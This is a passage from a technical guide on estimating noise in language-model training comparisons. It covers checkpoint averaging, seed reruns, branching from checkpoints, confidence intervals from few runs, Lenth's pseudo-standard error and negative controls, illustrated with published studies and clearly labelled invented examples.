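The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) explains the effect on noise with a model of a single weight. Let $x_t$ be the weight's distance from its best value, $d$ the curvature of the loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\xi_t$ the random error from the batch, with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. Each step gives

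$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta d)\,x_t-\eta\,\xi_t.$$

At a constant learning rate, the variance of $x$ settles where the noise added by each step balances the shrinkage. Setting $v=(1-\eta d)^2v+\eta^2\sigma_\xi^2$ gives

$$v=\frac{\eta\,\sigma_\xi^2}{d\,(2-\eta d)}\approx\frac{\eta\,\sigma_\xi^2}{2d}.$$

In this model, a tenfold lower learning rate eventually reduces the standard deviation of the weight by a factor of about 3.2. It also makes neighbouring checkpoints more alike, because the correlation between values $k$ steps apart is $(1-\eta d)^k$. For checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the correlation is 0.37 when $\eta d=0.001$ and 0.90 when $\eta d=0.0001$ (the last row of the table above). Real models have billions of weights with different curvatures, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

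Checkpoints from before the learning-rate decay tend to overstate the noise in the finished model's scores. Checkpoints from the decay itself are few and closely correlated, and their loss often falls quickly along a curve. A team can report one estimate for each phase, but it should not compute a single standard deviation across both.

A small wobble after decay also does not imply small run noise. According to the analysis in *Scaling Collapse*, lowering the learning rate reduces later fluctuations, but the spread between runs reflects all the noise accumulated since the start. A run can have very steady final checkpoints and still end at a loss that is high by chance. Run noise depends on the training settings too. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the spread in validation loss across seeds was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes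 than at the best settings.

### Averaging scores and averaging weights

Averaging a domain's loss over several checkpoints reduces the wobble. With ten independent checkpoints per recipe, the Greek wobble falls from 0.003 to 0.00095 nats. The noise floor for comparing the recipes only falls from 0.010 to 0.009, because averaging doesn't reduce run noise or the noise from the choice of windows. The average also describes the model a little before the end of training. In the invented code example, it is 0.0045 nats above the trend's final value. This offset cancels if both recipes are improving at the same rate and the team averages over the same steps.

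Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging leads to better decisions by using 60-million-parameter models to predict which of two training data sets would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging the final five checkpoints at both sizes raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean score over 30 tasks, measured in bits per byte. Across the 20 individual benchmarks in the paper's main comparison, prediction accuracy rose on ten, fell on five and stayed the same on five, and no change exceeded 1.6 percentage points.

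Another method is to average the checkpoints' weights and score the merged model. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) merged the last four checkpoints at each evaluation and used the rank correlation between score and training step to measure how consistently scores rose. Merging increased the correlation on 13 of 14 benchmarks. It rose from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE but fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU. Longer averages were not always better, as merging 12 checkpoints instead of four lowered the RACE correlation to 0.48.

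Wang and colleagues predict that merging $N$ checkpoints divides the variance of the weight noise by $N$, assuming that the noise in nearby checkpoints is independent. If the noise in adjacent checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, and this halves with each further checkpoint, merging four divides the variance by only 1.9. They also describe merging as reducing variance between runs, but the runs they show in support used different training data. Testing this claim would require repeated runs of one recipe.

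Merged models are poorly suited to estimating the wobble. Two consecutive merges of four checkpoints share three of them, so their scores are close. If the original noise is independent and the loss responds roughly linearly to it, the true standard deviation of the merged scores is $\sigma/2$, but estimating it from successive differences gives $\sigma/4$. It is also unfair to compare a merged model under one recipe with an ordinary checkpoint under another, because merging often lowers the loss by itself.

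### A gain that reversed over six checkpoints

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) shows how misleading a single checkpoint can be. The researchers tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, improves a language model that then trains on ordinary data. They compared models with and without the warm-up at three sizes and on four data mixtures, which gave 12 pairs of 10,000-step runs. One of their tests was BLiMP, which measures how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

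For one pair of 500-million-parameter models, the warm-up seemed to raise the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the effect was −0.28 points, and the score was higher with the warm-up at only two of the six. The standard deviation of the effect across the six checkpoints was 2.02 points. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the average effect would have a standard error of 0.82 points, so it is not evidence that the warm-up lowers the score either.

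On BLiMP, the estimates from the final checkpoint and the checkpoint average had different signs in six of the 12 pairs and differed by a mean of 1.50 points. For the average of ten other benchmarks, the signs matched in every pair and the mean difference was 0.54 points. A team that looked only at final checkpoints would not have known that the BLiMP results were so much less reliable.

Chance may not explain all of these reversals. The learning rate fell only during the last 1,000 steps, so only one of the six checkpoints, step 10,000, came after the decay. The warm-up may have a different effect after decay, in which case the average mixes two effects. Yamaguchi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis without the final checkpoint, but this cannot show what several fully decayed checkpoints would have scored.

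They also trained three pairs of 3-billion-parameter models with different seeds, so checkpoint noise can be compared with run noise. One test measured the loss on texts that repeat a list of nouns. In the first pair, the warm-up changed this loss by −0.073 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.024 across the six checkpoints. Under the paper's rule that the mean must exceed this standard deviation, the gain was stable. The change was +0.014 in the second pair and −0.040 in the third.

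The standard deviation of these three averages is 0.044. It would be about 0.013 if independent noise in each checkpoint were the only source of variation. On BLiMP, the same calculation for the same models gives an observed standard deviation of 0.61 points and a predicted one of 0.59. Three pairs are too few to measure either standard deviation precisely, but the noun-list result shows that a steady gain across one run's checkpoints can become a loss with another seed.

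## Repeating the run, exactly or with a tiny change

The checkpoints of a run all share the same chance effects, so a team has to train again to measure them. The direct method is to train the same recipe several times and see how much each domain's loss varies. Five runs take five times as much compute as one. Restarting from a saved checkpoint or stopping at three runs takes less, but either shortcut can make the estimated noise floor much too low.

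### The procedure

1. Decide what may differ between the runs. This normally includes the initial weights and the order of the data. If each run draws its training text from a larger supply, the draw should differ too, and so should the hardware if later runs will use other machines.
2. Train the recipe $J$ times to the same final step, changing nothing else.
3. Score the $J$ final checkpoints on the same windows in one session.
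4. For each domain, take the standard deviation of the $J$ losses, dividing by $J-1$ as for windows. This is the run noise, $\hat\sigma_{\text{run}}$.
5. Report it with the number of runs and a list of what differed between them.

Suppose the invented team trains recipe A five times with new seeds, and the losses on the legal domain are 2.000, 2.007, 1.994, 2.004 and 1.995 nats. Their mean is 2.000 and their squared deviations add up to 0.000126, so the run noise is $\sqrt{0.000126/4}=0.0056$ nats. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.0056=0.0079$ nats. The shift of 0.010 between the team's two checkpoints was 11.5 paired standard errors from zero, but it is only 1.3 of these standard deviations, so it is weak evidence that the recipes differ.

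The extra runs also make the comparison more precise. If the team compares one run of recipe B with the average of the five runs of A, the standard deviation of the difference is $0.0056\times\sqrt{1+1/5}=0.0061$. More runs of A can't bring it below 0.0056, because the single run of B still contributes its full run-to-run variation.

An exact rerun uses the same recipe and the same seed. If the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, every loss would match to the last digit, and the rerun would test the software but not measure run noise. In practice, exact repetition requires special settings, and even these can fail. For some of the runs in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, the researcher turned on the training software's deterministic mode, but a strict check showed that this mode did not guarantee identical reruns.

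### Why a tiny change can stand in for a new seed

When the arithmetic is not repeatable, an exact rerun can reveal about as much run noise as a new seed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained small networks hundreds of times, varying one source of randomness at a time. For an image classifier, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0083 when only the order of GPU arithmetic varied and 0.0072 when all the sources varied together. These values are about the same given the error bars.

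They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They picked one initial weight at random and moved it to the next number that a 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They did this 100 times, with a different weight each time. One test used a small recurrent language model with a perplexity of about 75 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

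| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of perplexity over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| All initial weights | 0.20 |
| Random operations during training, such as dropout | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.18 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.19 |

Each of these four values corresponds to about 0.0025 nats. A standard deviation estimated from 100 runs has a relative error of about 7%, so the four are indistinguishable.

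Tiny changes grow because a slightly different weight produces a slightly different gradient, which changes how far every other weight moves at the next step, and those changes alter the next gradient. If the difference grew by 1% per step, an initial difference of $10^{-10}$ would reach 0.1 after about 2,100 steps. Growth stops once the two runs are as different as two unrelated runs of the recipe, so the size of the first change hardly matters. A network without hidden layers doesn't have this instability, because training always leads to the same best solution. One-bit changes to such a network gave the loss a standard deviation of only about $10^{-7}$.

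The gap between two runs can shrink as training continues. After three passes through the training images, a classifier with one changed bit differed from the original by 10 percentage points in accuracy, but by the end of training they differed by only about 0.1 points. Run noise measured in the middle of training can therefore be much larger than the noise in finished models.

In other experiments, a tiny change did not always produce as much variation as a new seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied a single weight of an image classifier by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and original networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. After short training, the figures were 7.0–7.5% and about 8.5%, so the tiny change had not yet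 had its full effect. On a simple test of handwritten digits, Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change produced only half the spread in loss that came from varying all sources of randomness.

A further problem is that the networks in these two studies trained on the same data many times, while a language model often trains on most of its text only once. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, the seed determines both the initial weights and the text the model trains on. If instability alone caused the run noise, giving two different architectures the same seed would not make their noise more similar, because the architectures already differ by far more than one bit.

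Yet sharing seeds did seem to make comparisons between models less noisy. For models with 16 and 32 expert subnetworks, the standard deviations of the English validation loss over three seeds were 0.0104 and 0.0101 nats. If the runs were independent, the difference between the two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.0145 nats. Across pairs with the same seed, it was 0.0003. Of the 18 comparisons in the paper (nine pairs of models in two languages), 15 had a smaller spread than independence implies. The evidence is limited, since there were only three seeds and the comparisons overlap. A likely reason for the smaller spread is that paired models were trained on the same text. A rerun with one changed weight also uses the same text, so it would not measure the noise from the choice of documents.

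A tiny change at the first step saves no computation, so a team training from scratch might as well use a new seed. The result's more useful implication is that any change to training, including a deliberate one, should introduce run noise, so a team can infer the noise from runs with such changes.

### Branching from a saved checkpoint

Restarting from a checkpoint saves computation. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, tested how much difference a tiny change at a checkpoint makes. They trained a language model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At each of ten checkpoints, they made two copies of the training state, changed the weights of one copy in a random direction by about a hundred-thousandth of their size, and continued training both on identical batches. Changing the optimizer's running averages of past gradients instead of the weights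 had a similar effect.

The result depended strongly on the checkpoint:

| Measure | Branches from step 2,000 | Branches from step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the copies' weight updates after 200 steps, relative to their size | 96% | 4% |
| Tokens with a different top prediction after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Identical generated texts after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |
| Unchanged benchmark answers after 1,000 steps | 87% | 99% |

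The average held-out loss differed by at most 0.06 nats, even when more than a quarter of top predictions had changed. Many of the changed predictions were near ties, where a small shift in probability can put a different token first. Improvements on some tokens also offset declines on others. Answers to questions about everyday physics showed the same pattern. In one case, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56.0%.

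A noise floor of 0.06 nats would be six times the hypothetical shift of 0.010, although it is small compared with the fall in validation loss from 5.48 to 3.92 during training. When Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo 2 1B, the average difference was only 0.0006 nats after 200 steps and 0.0002 after 1,000. That model had already finished its original training, and its peak learning rate in the continuation was one-fortieth of the small model's.

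The learning rate probably explains much of the contrast between the two checkpoints too. In the small model's schedule, it was at 87% of its peak at step 2,000 and 23% at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final difference between updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the paper's own measure of sensitivity. All ten checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell as the model matured, so the data can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the model's maturity. In runs with other seeds, the checkpoints that scored as most sensitive were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so no fixed step is safe for every run.

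A branch from a late checkpoint understates run noise because it inherits all the luck from before the branch. If the noise before and after it is independent, then

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2=\sigma_{\text{before}}^2+\sigma_{\text{after}}^2,$$

and the spread between branches estimates only $\sigma_{\text{after}}$. In the invented legal domain, if three quarters of the variance arose before the branch, the branches would have a standard deviation of 0.0028 nats instead of 0.0056. A low learning rate makes matters worse, because the branches have little opportunity to separate before training ends.

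Changing the order of the data after the branch helps, but does not recover the earlier luck. In a version of the OLMo experiment with a different optimizer, Liu and colleagues gave one copy new data for 200 steps. This changed 13.3% of top predictions when it began at step 250, 8.7% at step 1,000 and 3.0% at step 2,000. Perturbing the training state at step 1,000 changed at most 1.9%, so new data had a much larger effect than a tiny change to the model. (For the small model, they report that a new batch order changed the held-out loss by about 0.5 nats. This is nearly thirty times the largest seed spread in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, so it probably has some cause other than ordinary run noise.)

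Early branches are safer but save less compute. Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers identically up to a certain point and only then let random factors differ between runs. When the variation started after 50 of 500 passes through the data, the final spread was nearly as large as when the runs differed from the start, and later starts reduced it gradually. Branching after 50 passes saves only 10% of the compute for a run.

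A late branch is the right design for one comparison, between two recipes that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in the final stage of training. Both recipes share the random variation from earlier training, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Branches with new data orders then measure the remaining noise. The result applies only to that starting checkpoint, because the final stage could have a different effect on another one.

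### Crossing windows with reruns

Part of the run noise may come from the particular text in the evaluation. A run may happen to predict the team's 40 judgments well without being better at legal text in general. The team can check by scoring every rerun on separate parts of the domain and seeing whether a run that does well on one part also does well on another.

Suppose the invented team divides its eight legal windows into two groups of four, and averages the losses within each group.

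| Run | First four windows | Last four windows | Whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0153 | 1.9847 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 2.0225 | 1.9915 | 2.007 |
| 3 | 2.0085 | 1.9795 | 1.994 |
| 4 | 2.0186 | 1.9894 | 2.004 |
| 5 | 2.0101 | 1.9799 | 1.995 |

Run 2 is the worst on both halves and run 3 is the best. To measure this agreement, the team subtracts each column's mean, which removes the effect of the text's difficulty. It then multiplies each run's two deviations, adds the five products and divides by four. This covariance is 0.0000313, and its square root is 0.0056. The covariance is 99% of the variance of the whole-domain losses, which is 0.0000315, so nearly all the run noise reflects real differences in how well the runs predict legal text.

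In the additive model, the covariance between separate windows across runs estimates $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_C^2$, the sum of the variance from random differences between runs and the variance from fluctuations between checkpoints. The model-specific departures $I$ drop out if they are independent from window to window. If the two groups contained pieces of the same judgments, they would share those departures, which would look like real differences in quality. The team therefore has to keep related documents in the same group.

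With $K$ equal windows, the team can average the covariances over all pairs. Jordan gives a formula that avoids computing each pair:

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{real}}^2=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\bar L)-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{w=1}^{K}\operatorname{Var}(L_w)\right).$$

All variances here are across runs. $K^2$ times the variance of the domain's loss equals the sum of the window variances and the covariances of all $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of windows. Subtracting the window variances and dividing by $K(K-1)$ leaves the average covariance. The proof doesn't depend on how the evaluator scores the items, so the formula works for losses as well as errors. The estimate can be negative when the true value is small, in which case the data show no real difference between runs.

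Jordan developed the formula for image classifiers and found almost the opposite of the invented legal result. Across 60,000 runs, accuracy on a 10,000-image test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited images of the same kind was only 0.033 points. Similarly, when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 points on the other.

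The contrast arises mainly because accuracy counts each image as either right or wrong. Many images are borderline, and chance in training can determine whether a run classifies them correctly. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of runs and another by 60.7%. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Treating all the images as independent coin flips, each with its own probability, predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149.

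A legal window averages 100,000 token losses, so independent fluctuations mostly cancel, and a small improvement across all tokens remains visible. Training length may also matter. For Jordan's classifiers after only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 on unlimited images, so most of the noise came from real differences between runs. Language models may be more like these classifiers because they often stop training while their loss is still falling.

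The invented numbers have this behaviour built in, but real losses can show it too. *Does the Mixer Matter?* compared an attention-only model with a hybrid that has recurrent layers, using three pairs of runs. The difference in Greek test loss had a standard deviation of 0.0148 nats across the pairs. Resampling the test documents gave an interval of about ±0.0016 for the average of the three differences. This implies a standard error of at most about 0.0014 for one pair, so the choice of documents could explain only around 1% of the variance between pairs.

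Smaller domains can fall in between. The invented Greek domain has 100 windows of 1,000 tokens, a run term of 0.005, a checkpoint term of 0.003 and a model-specific term of 0.04. Run noise measured from reruns on those windows would be 0.0071 nats, while the covariance would give 0.0058. About a third of the variance between reruns comes from the small sample, and more Greek text would reduce that share.

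Run noise may also depend on how well the training data covers the domain. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimated real spread was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. If language models behave similarly, domains that the training data barely covers will have more run noise than familiar ones, even with unlimited evaluation text.

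### How uncertain an estimate from a few runs is

For $J$ independent, normally distributed losses, the 95% interval for the true run noise is

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{run}}\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{to}\quad\hat\sigma_{\text{run}}\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. The last column of the table applies this to the invented estimate of 0.0056 nats, as if it had come from each number of runs.

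| Runs | Interval as a multiple of the estimate | Interval in nats for an estimate of 0.0056 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 0.0025 to 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.0029 to 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.0034 to 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.0039 to 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.0043 to 0.0082 |

With five runs, the shift of 0.010 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. With three runs, the interval is so wide that the estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude. The upper limits on the noise matter most, because a few runs can easily give similar scores by chance and make the noise look much smaller than it is.

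The same uncertainty affects comparisons between domains. If two domains have equal run noise and the team estimates each domain's noise from three independent runs, one estimate will be more than 6.2 times the other about 5% of the time. A ratio of two or three is therefore little evidence that one domain is noisier.

### Run noise in different domains

This makes the per-language results in *Does the Mixer Matter?* hard to interpret. For the attention-only model, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.0018 nats on the Greek test text and 0.0040 on the English. The earlier figures of 0.0013 and 0.0067 came from rerunning the same seeds in deterministic mode. A hybrid with three recurrent layers per attention layer had a larger standard deviation on Greek (0.0142) than on English (0.0049). The paper attributes the hybrid's large spread on the Greek validation text mainly to one seed.

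None of these ratios between languages exceeds 6.2. The two languages may respond differently to each architecture, but chance alone is also enough to explain the ratios. A team that had trained only one of these models would have chosen very different noise floors for the two languages, with little reason to trust the difference.

One remedy is to combine several sets of reruns. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained models with 1.27 billion parameters and 54 different tokenizers, and measured bits per byte on the same sentences in 31 languages. They trained models with further seeds for five of the tokenizers and pooled the variances separately for each language:

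$$\hat\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2=\frac{\sum_i(J_i-1)\,s_i^2}{\sum_i(J_i-1)},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation across the $J_i$ runs with tokenizer $i$. This gives each language its own estimate without rerunning every model, but it assumes that the noise is the same for all tokenizers.

For the eight models trained with three seeds each in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, the formula gives 0.0073 nats for Greek and 0.0074 for English. The two languages look equally noisy, although nearly half of the pooled Greek variance comes from the one hybrid. If the models' runs were independent, the 95% interval would span about 0.75 to 1.5 times each estimate. The models share seeds, so the true intervals are probably wider.

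The choice of threshold matters as well as the noise estimate. For a single language, Meister and colleagues call a difference between two runs larger than seed variation if it exceeds one pooled standard deviation. Two runs that differ only in seed would exceed that threshold about 48% of the time, so about 15 of the 31 languages would pass it by chance. For averages over languages, they use a stricter threshold of about two standard deviations of the difference.

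The evidence for their main finding is stronger. In all 31 languages, the standard deviation across the 54 tokenizers was larger than the standard deviation across seeds. If the tokenizer had no effect, the two would be about equal, and the one across seeds would often be larger.

Run noise can be smaller or larger than the error from having a limited number of test items. Meister and colleagues found that it was smaller for 16 of 24 languages on a multilingual grammar test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that it was larger when they trained an existing model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a fixed test, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the training variation at about twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation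 across seeds is 2.5 times as large. With only three runs, the confidence interval for this ratio extends down to 1.3.

The noise also varied greatly between the test's domains. The logic scores were 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. A change of seed could alter how a model answered a whole class of logic questions, so errors were not independent and adding more questions would not have removed this variation. In one case, the share of true statements that the model labeled true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it answered "unknown" instead.

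Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may fail in this way while the others stay close together. If so, the scores are not normally distributed, and neither the standard deviation nor its interval describes them well. Three runs would then all succeed about 30% of the time, so a team with three similar runs might not have seen a failure yet. The team should therefore report the individual losses as well as their spread.

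They also calculate how many runs it would take to detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$J\gtrsim2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

This gives about 11 runs of each recipe for their largest measured effect, 6.3 points, and seven for the invented legal shift of 0.010 nats. But the run noise of 0.0056 comes from only five runs, and using the limits of its interval instead gives anything from three to 55 runs of each recipe.

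## Estimating noise from reruns that carry an intervention

Few teams can repeat every recipe several times, but many have a collection of runs that each differ from one baseline by a single change, such as a different optimizer, a missing normalisation layer or added legal text. If none of these changes should affect code, the runs' code losses differ mainly by chance, and the team can estimate run noise from their spread without training anything new. The method relies on the previous section's finding that any change to training, however small, tends to introduce run noise. The estimate is usually too large, because interventions have real effects on more domains than the team expects, but it can also be too small, which is harder to notice.

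### What the spread measures

Let $\mu$ be the baseline recipe's average loss on a control domain, $\tau_j$ the true effect of intervention $j$ on that domain, and $r$ the chance error of each run, with variance $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$. The baseline run scores $L_0=\mu+r_0$ and the run with intervention $j$ scores $L_j=\mu+\tau_j+r_j$. The change is then

$$\Delta_j=L_j-L_0=\tau_j+r_j-r_0.$$

Every change contains the same baseline error $r_0$. It shifts them all together and cancels when the team subtracts their mean to calculate a standard deviation. If $s_\Delta^2$ is the variance of the changes across interventions and $s_\tau^2$ the variance of the true effects, then

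$$E(s_\Delta^2)=\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+s_\tau^2.$$

Suppose the invented team has eight such runs, with changes in code loss of −0.006, −0.003, −0.001, 0.003, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.014 nats. Their standard deviation is 0.0072. The formula gives the same value if the true run noise on code is 0.004 and the interventions' effects have a standard deviation of 0.006, since $\sqrt{0.004^2+0.006^2}=0.0072$. The team would then overestimate run noise by 80%. More interventions would not help, since even a hundred would only make the estimate of 0.0072 more precise.

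An estimate that is too large on average still gives a usable upper limit. With normal noise and eight runs, the true run noise is below $1.8\,s_\Delta$ (here 0.013 nats) with 95% confidence. Real effects only make this limit more conservative. The estimate $s_\Delta$ itself is not a safe upper limit, because it would fall below the true run noise 57% of the time if the interventions had no effect.

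The average of the eight changes is 0.004, which is within one standard deviation of zero and so is only weak evidence that the interventions harm code. Even if they had no effect, the baseline's error and the average error of the other eight runs would give this mean a standard deviation of $0.004\times\sqrt{1+1/8}=0.0042$. The baseline's error shifts all eight changes by the same amount, so a lucky baseline makes every intervention look more harmful than it is.

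### Eight changes and an unlucky baseline

Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* gives enough numbers to show both problems. He trained a 163-million-parameter baseline model once, getting a loss of 3.692 nats on his test set, and compared it with eight versions that each had one change. Six changes lowered the loss and two raised it by about 0.18. He then trained six more unmodified models with other random seeds. These losses are for the whole test set rather than separate domains.

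The eight modified runs have a standard deviation of 0.104 nats, or 0.030 without the two harmful changes. The seven unmodified runs have a standard deviation of 0.012, so both noise estimates from the modified runs are far too large.

The original baseline was also the worst of the seven unmodified runs. Its loss was 0.017 nats above their mean, so every change looked 0.017 nats better than it would have against the mean. The table compares the six apparent improvements with the mean instead. The last column divides each difference by 0.013, the standard deviation of the difference between one run and the mean of seven.

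| Change | Against the original baseline | Against the mean of seven | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 32-bit arithmetic | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.4 |
| Gradient clipping | −0.014 | +0.004 | 0.3 |
| Attention biases | −0.023 | −0.005 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2's weight decay | −0.049 | −0.031 | 2.4 |
| No dropout | −0.051 | −0.033 | 2.5 |
| Learning-rate schedule | −0.090 | −0.072 | 5.5 |

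Two of the six improvements become slight losses, and a third almost disappears.

Thomas argues, more optimistically, that most of the noise comes from the initial weights, so changes that keep those weights have a lower noise floor. In his three overlapping sets of three runs, the standard deviation is 0.019 when everything random varies, 0.0085 when only the initial weights vary and 0.0061 when only the randomness during training varies. (His published figures for the last two, 0.012 and 0.0087, are too large because he did not divide the sums of squares by anything.) With only three runs in each set, a threefold ratio between two standard deviations could easily arise by chance, so these results do not establish the lower floor.

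### A factorial study that repeated its runs

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, first estimated noise from the interventions themselves and then repeated every run, so the two estimates can be compared. The study used small language models with about 51 million active parameters, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. It tested five changes: mixture-of-experts layers (E), the Muon optimizer (M), a hybrid with recurrent layers (H), extra normalisation (S) and an attention gate (G). Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two seeds.

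In this design, the effect of a change is a contrast, which is the average loss of the eight runs that have the change minus the average of the eight that do not. Each average has variance $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/8$, so a contrast from one seed has a standard error of $\sigma_{\text{run}}/2$. The 16 runs give 15 contrasts. Five are for single changes, and ten are for interactions between two changes, in which one alters the benefit of the other. Each contrast also includes an interaction among three or four changes, which the selected runs cannot separate out.

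With only the first seed, there are no repeats from which to estimate noise. Sengupta used the pseudo-standard error, a method that the statistician Russell Lenth proposed in 1989 for this situation. It assumes that most contrasts are pure noise. The median absolute value of normal noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation, so 1.5 times the median recovers the standard deviation, and a few large effects hardly move a median. The published contrasts for the first seed give the following calculation:

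1. The median absolute value of the 15 contrasts is 0.0094 nats. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.0141.
2. Contrasts larger than 2.5 times this, or 0.035, are probably real effects. This removes E (0.0964), M (0.0486) and H (0.0369).
3. The median of the remaining 12 is 0.0068. Multiplying by 1.5 gives the pseudo-standard error, 0.0102.

Since the standard error of a contrast is half the run noise, this implies run noise of 0.020 nats. The repeated runs gave 0.0036 nats, less than a fifth of that.

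The assumption failed because the median contrast, 0.0094, was a real effect. It was an interaction between E and M, and it came out at 0.0090 with the second seed. The next table shows the consequences. The first margin uses Lenth's usual multiplier for 15 contrasts, about 2.6, and is meant for judging one contrast at a time. The second is Sengupta's stricter margin for judging all 15 contrasts together, applied to the average of two seeds.

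| Source of the noise estimate | Run noise | Margin for a contrast | Contrasts beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the effects | 0.020 | 0.026 | E, M, H |
| Repeated runs | 0.0036 | 0.0043 | E, M, H, S and six interactions |

The inflated estimate hid all six interactions and a gain of 0.019 nats from extra normalisation. The largest interaction, between M and H, was 0.012 nats. If the higher-order effects are negligible, using one of these two changes reduces the benefit of the other by about 0.024 nats, which is more than the gain from S.

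The estimate from repeats pools differences between the two seeds, so it would be too large if one seed's data were harder for every model. Such a shift cancels in the contrasts, so we can check the estimate by measuring how much the two seeds' contrasts disagree. The average squared disagreement over the 15 contrasts is 0.0000072. The expected value of this average is $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/2$, which gives run noise of 0.0038, close to the published figure.

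A median protects against a few large effects but not against many small ones. In the invented code example, 1.5 times the median distance from the median change is 0.009 nats, which is no better than the ordinary standard deviation of 0.0072. Lenth's method should work better on a control domain than on the domains the interventions target, because more of the effects on a control domain may be close to zero. The team can check the noise estimate by repeating a few of the modified runs. For each repeated intervention, half the squared difference between its two losses estimates $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ without any contribution from $\tau_j$.

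### Negative controls, A/A tests and placebos

A domain that the interventions should not affect is like a negative control, which epidemiologists have long used to check their studies. A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot plausibly affect. For example, a flu vaccine cannot prevent deaths outside the flu season. If vaccinated people also die less often outside the season, they were probably healthier to begin with, and that difference will distort the comparison during the season.

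Companies that test changes to their websites use A/A tests, in which two random groups of visitors get the same version. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should find a difference in about 5% of such trials. If it finds one in 15%, the company is underestimating the noise. The equivalent in training is to compare two runs of an unchanged recipe using the same procedure the team will use for A and B.

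An A/A test measures noise, while a negative control detects an unwanted effect. A control domain can serve either purpose, but the team cannot use the same number for both. Suppose the code loss rises by 0.012 nats under recipe B. If the team uses this rise to estimate noise, it cannot also count the rise as evidence of a side effect, because it would be comparing the rise with itself. The team needs the repeated runs or the other interventions to judge whether 0.012 nats is unusual for code.

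A team might also subtract the control domain's change from the target domain's change, hoping to remove the luck that a run has on all text. Suppose both domains have the same run noise and their errors have correlation $\rho$ within a run. Each change then has variance $2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$, and their difference has variance

$$4\sigma_{\text{run}}^2(1-\rho).$$

Subtraction therefore reduces the noise only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, it increases the variance by 60%.

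Another option is a placebo, an intervention of the same size that doesn't target the content of interest. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* includes one. The researchers trained small chess models with 90% of the training signal removed for moves made in response to check. These models needed a loss 0.40 nats lower on other positions to respond to check as well as models trained on the full signal. Removing the same density of randomly chosen moves caused no delay, so the delay came from which moves were missing rather than how many. A team that removes legal documents could also train a few models with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens removed instead. These runs would show the effect of having less data, and the spread in their results would estimate run noise.

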